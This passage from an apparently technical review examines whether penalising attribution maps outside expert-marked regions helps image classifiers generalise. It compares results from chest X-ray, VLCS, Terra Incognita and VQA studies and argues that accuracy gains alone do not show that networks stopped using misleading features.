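Results on real images were less encouraging. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, trained ResNet-18 networks on two sets of chest X-rays. In the task of detecting an enlarged heart, 90% of the sick patients in the training data came from one hospital dataset, while 90% of those in the test data came from another. In the pneumonia task, they similarly reversed the link between the disease and the direction of the X-ray beam between the training and test data.

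They compared ordinary training with the penalty of Ross and colleagues and four other methods:

- *GradMask* penalises gradients of the difference between the two class scores outside a marked region.
- *ActDiff* shuffles the pixels outside the region and penalises any change this makes to the network's internal activations.
- The *adversarial* method trains a second network to tell those activations apart, and trains the classifier to prevent it.
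- The *masked* method simply trains on the shuffled images.

The table gives averages over ten runs. AUC measures how well the network separates sick from healthy patients, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Overlap compares the marked region with an equal number of the highest-scoring IG pixels. It is the area they share divided by the total area they cover together.

| Training | Hospital shift, AUC | Hospital shift, overlap | View shift, AUC | View shift, overlap |
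|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Ross and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |

Under the view shift, ActDiff had the best AUC but the lowest overlap. Under the hospital shift, the masked method had the best AUC, although its overlap was well below that of ActDiff and GradMask. The penalty of Ross and colleagues, which had worked well on digits, did not help under either shift. AUC and overlap did rise together on a synthetic task, counting crosses, in which the misleading feature was a clearly separate object, a box in the corner.

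When the researchers removed the link between disease and hospital, GradMask still increased the overlap, from 0.42 to 0.48, but AUC barely changed, from 0.93 to 0.94. ActDiff lowered AUC to 0.63, with large differences between runs.

Viviano and colleagues now doubt that attribution maps can diagnose whether a model has overfitted. Their results show that a map's overlap with an expert's region poorly predicts accuracy on other data. But overlap measures plausibility, so a low value doesn't show that the maps were unfaithful. The networks may have responded to areas outside the region, which in the hospital data was only a circle that cut off the edges of the image. Occlusion, which uses no gradients, gave a similar result for ActDiff under the view shift, with overlap falling from 0.08 to 0.04.

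Penalizing attributions outside the lungs also can't remove a misleading cue inside them. The direction of the X-ray beam changes how the lungs look, and a convolutional network can learn a pattern inside the lungs and respond to it anywhere in the image. The study used small samples and severe shifts, so weaker shifts might give a different result.

### Recent methods on VLCS and Terra Incognita

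Two recent methods try to do without an expert's marks. The benchmarks are VLCS, which has photographs of five kinds of object from four collections, and Terra Incognita, which has photographs of animals from cameras at four locations. Researchers train a network on one collection or location and test it on the others.

*From Attribution to Action* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces ALIGN, which trains a second network to produce a mask. The mask should mark a region that lets the classifier recognise the object and leaves it unsure when only the rest is visible. ALIGN then trains the classifier to make its GradCAM map match the mask. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces EGAT, which combines adversarial training with a term that makes the GradCAM map resemble a greyscale copy of the photograph.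 EGAT therefore treats brighter areas as more important, so a white wall counts for more than a black dog.

Both methods improve on ordinary training for most VLCS pairs. These are all the reported pairs on which they do worse:

| Method and benchmark | Trained on | Tested on | Ordinary accuracy | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALIGN, VLCS | VOC2007 | LabelMe | 59.43% | 56.89% |
| ALIGN, VLCS | Caltech101 | VOC2007 | 51.68% | 49.60% |
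| ALIGN, VLCS | SUN09 | VOC2007 | 64.65% | 61.01% |
| ALIGN, VLCS | SUN09 | Caltech101 | 73.37% | 65.77% |
| ALIGN, Terra Incognita | Location 43 | Location 38 | 40.75% | 39.24% |
| ALIGN, Terra Incognita | Location 43 | Location 46 | 40.70% | 37.32% |
| ALIGN, Terra Incognita | Location 43 | Location 100 | 38.51% | 29.46% |
| ALIGN, Terra Incognita | Location 46 | Location 100 | 54.70% | 42.48% |
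| ALIGN, Terra Incognita | Location 100 | Location 38 | 28.03% | 25.59% |
| ALIGN, Terra Incognita | Location 100 | Location 46 | 39.82% | 37.80% |
| EGAT, VLCS | Caltech101 | VOC2007 | 48.01% | 46.59% |

ALIGN is less accurate than ordinary training on 4 of 12 VLCS pairs and 6 of 12 Terra Incognita pairs, although Hong and colleagues describe it as consistently better. Its average accuracy on Terra Incognita is 0.7 points higher, but all of that gain comes from training at location 38 and testing at location 100, where ALIGN scored 43.01% and ordinary training scored 18.75%. Over the other 11 pairs, ALIGN is 1.5 points lower on average. By AUC, it is better on 8 of the 12 pairs.

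EGAT raises average accuracy on the VLCS pairs from 61.5% to 65.9%. On Terra Incognita, Chen and colleagues tested it only with photographs from the location it was trained on. Its accuracy was slightly lower than that of ordinary training at three of the four locations. When the photographs were altered by adversarial attacks, it was far more accurate than ordinary training.

These gains are hard to compare because scores from ordinary training vary so much between studies. For networks trained on Caltech101 and tested on LabelMe, ordinary training scored 38.89% with a ResNet-18 in the ALIGN study and 28.11% with a ResNet-50 in the EGAT study. EGAT raised its score to 38.15%, which is no better than the smaller ResNet-18 achieved with ordinary training.

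### Why higher accuracy doesn't prove that the maps are right

A penalty on gradients makes a network's output change more slowly as its input changes, which can help on new data whichever features the penalty targets. Ross and colleagues note that marking every feature as irrelevant gives an older, general method for improving generalisation. In the EGAT study, a gradient penalty with no mask raised average accuracy on the VLCS pairs to 63.6%, achieving nearly half of EGAT's gain, and beat EGAT on 3 of the 12 pairs.

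*A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) tested this explanation on networks that answer questions about images. On the benchmark VQA-CPv2, the most common answers to each type of question differ between training and test data, so a network that guesses from the question alone does badly. Two methods, HINT and SCR, try to make the network use the image by matching its gradients to scores for how relevant people considered each region. The researchers repeated the training with these scores reversed, and again with random scores.

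| Regions used in training | HINT, test accuracy | SCR, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Relevant according to people | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, new in every pass | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The correct regions gave no extra accuracy. A penalty that used no regions, and only pushed the scores of all answers towards zero on 1% of the data, reached 48.9% accuracy. All these methods lowered training accuracy, and they also lowered test accuracy on a version of the benchmark without the shift. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the methods worked by reducing the networks' reliance on which answers were common. Using the correct regions improved the maps a little, but with HINT the most sensitive region was among the three most relevant for only 30% of correct answers.

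Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, reply that human guidance can improve accuracy when training also teaches the network how to respond when important or unimportant regions are missing. They found that more plausible explanations were associated with higher accuracy only if the explanations were also faithful. A sensitivity test of EGAT suggests that the mask's content can matter. For networks trained on Caltech101, average accuracy on the other three collections was 38.4% with a very noisy greyscale mask, 41.3% with the usual one and 47.5% with masks drawn by people.

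The penalty can also be zero when the network uses the feature. Let x be 1 if the hospital tag is present and 0 if it is absent, and suppose the tag adds 3x² − 2x³ to the score for arthritis. The derivative is 6x − 6x², which is 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1. The penalty is therefore zero on every training image, yet removing the tag lowers the score by 1. IG from a baseline of 0 would reveal the network's use of the tag, because it would attribute the full change of 1 to it.

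Ross and colleagues' formula has another gap when there are two classes. If p is the probability of one class, the penalised gradient equals (1 − 2p) times the gradient of the difference between the logits. This is zero at p = 0.5, even if a slight change in the tag would decide the answer. *Right for Better Reasons* objects more broadly that input gradients only approximate the decision boundary. None of this shows that training often produces models that exploit such gaps, but higher accuracy can't rule them out.

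To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to train otherwise identical networks with the correct mask, with random masks of the same size, and with a penalty on the whole image. They would then measure accuracy on shifted data and the effect of manipulating the suspect feature, for example by removing the tag or pasting it onto other images.

| What the penalty did | Accuracy on shifted data | Effect of replacing the suspect feature |
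|---|---|---|
| Stopped the network using the feature | Higher with the correct mask than with the others | Near zero with the correct mask only |
| Smoothed the network in general | About equally high with every mask | Smaller by a similar amount with every mask |
| Hid the feature from the gradient | No special gain from the correct mask | Still large, although the gradient is near zero |

Shrestha and colleagues compared masks, and Ross and colleagues measured what happened when they removed or randomised the suspect feature. The ALIGN and EGAT studies did not combine these two tests on shifted data, so their accuracy figures don't show whether the networks stopped using misleading backgrounds.
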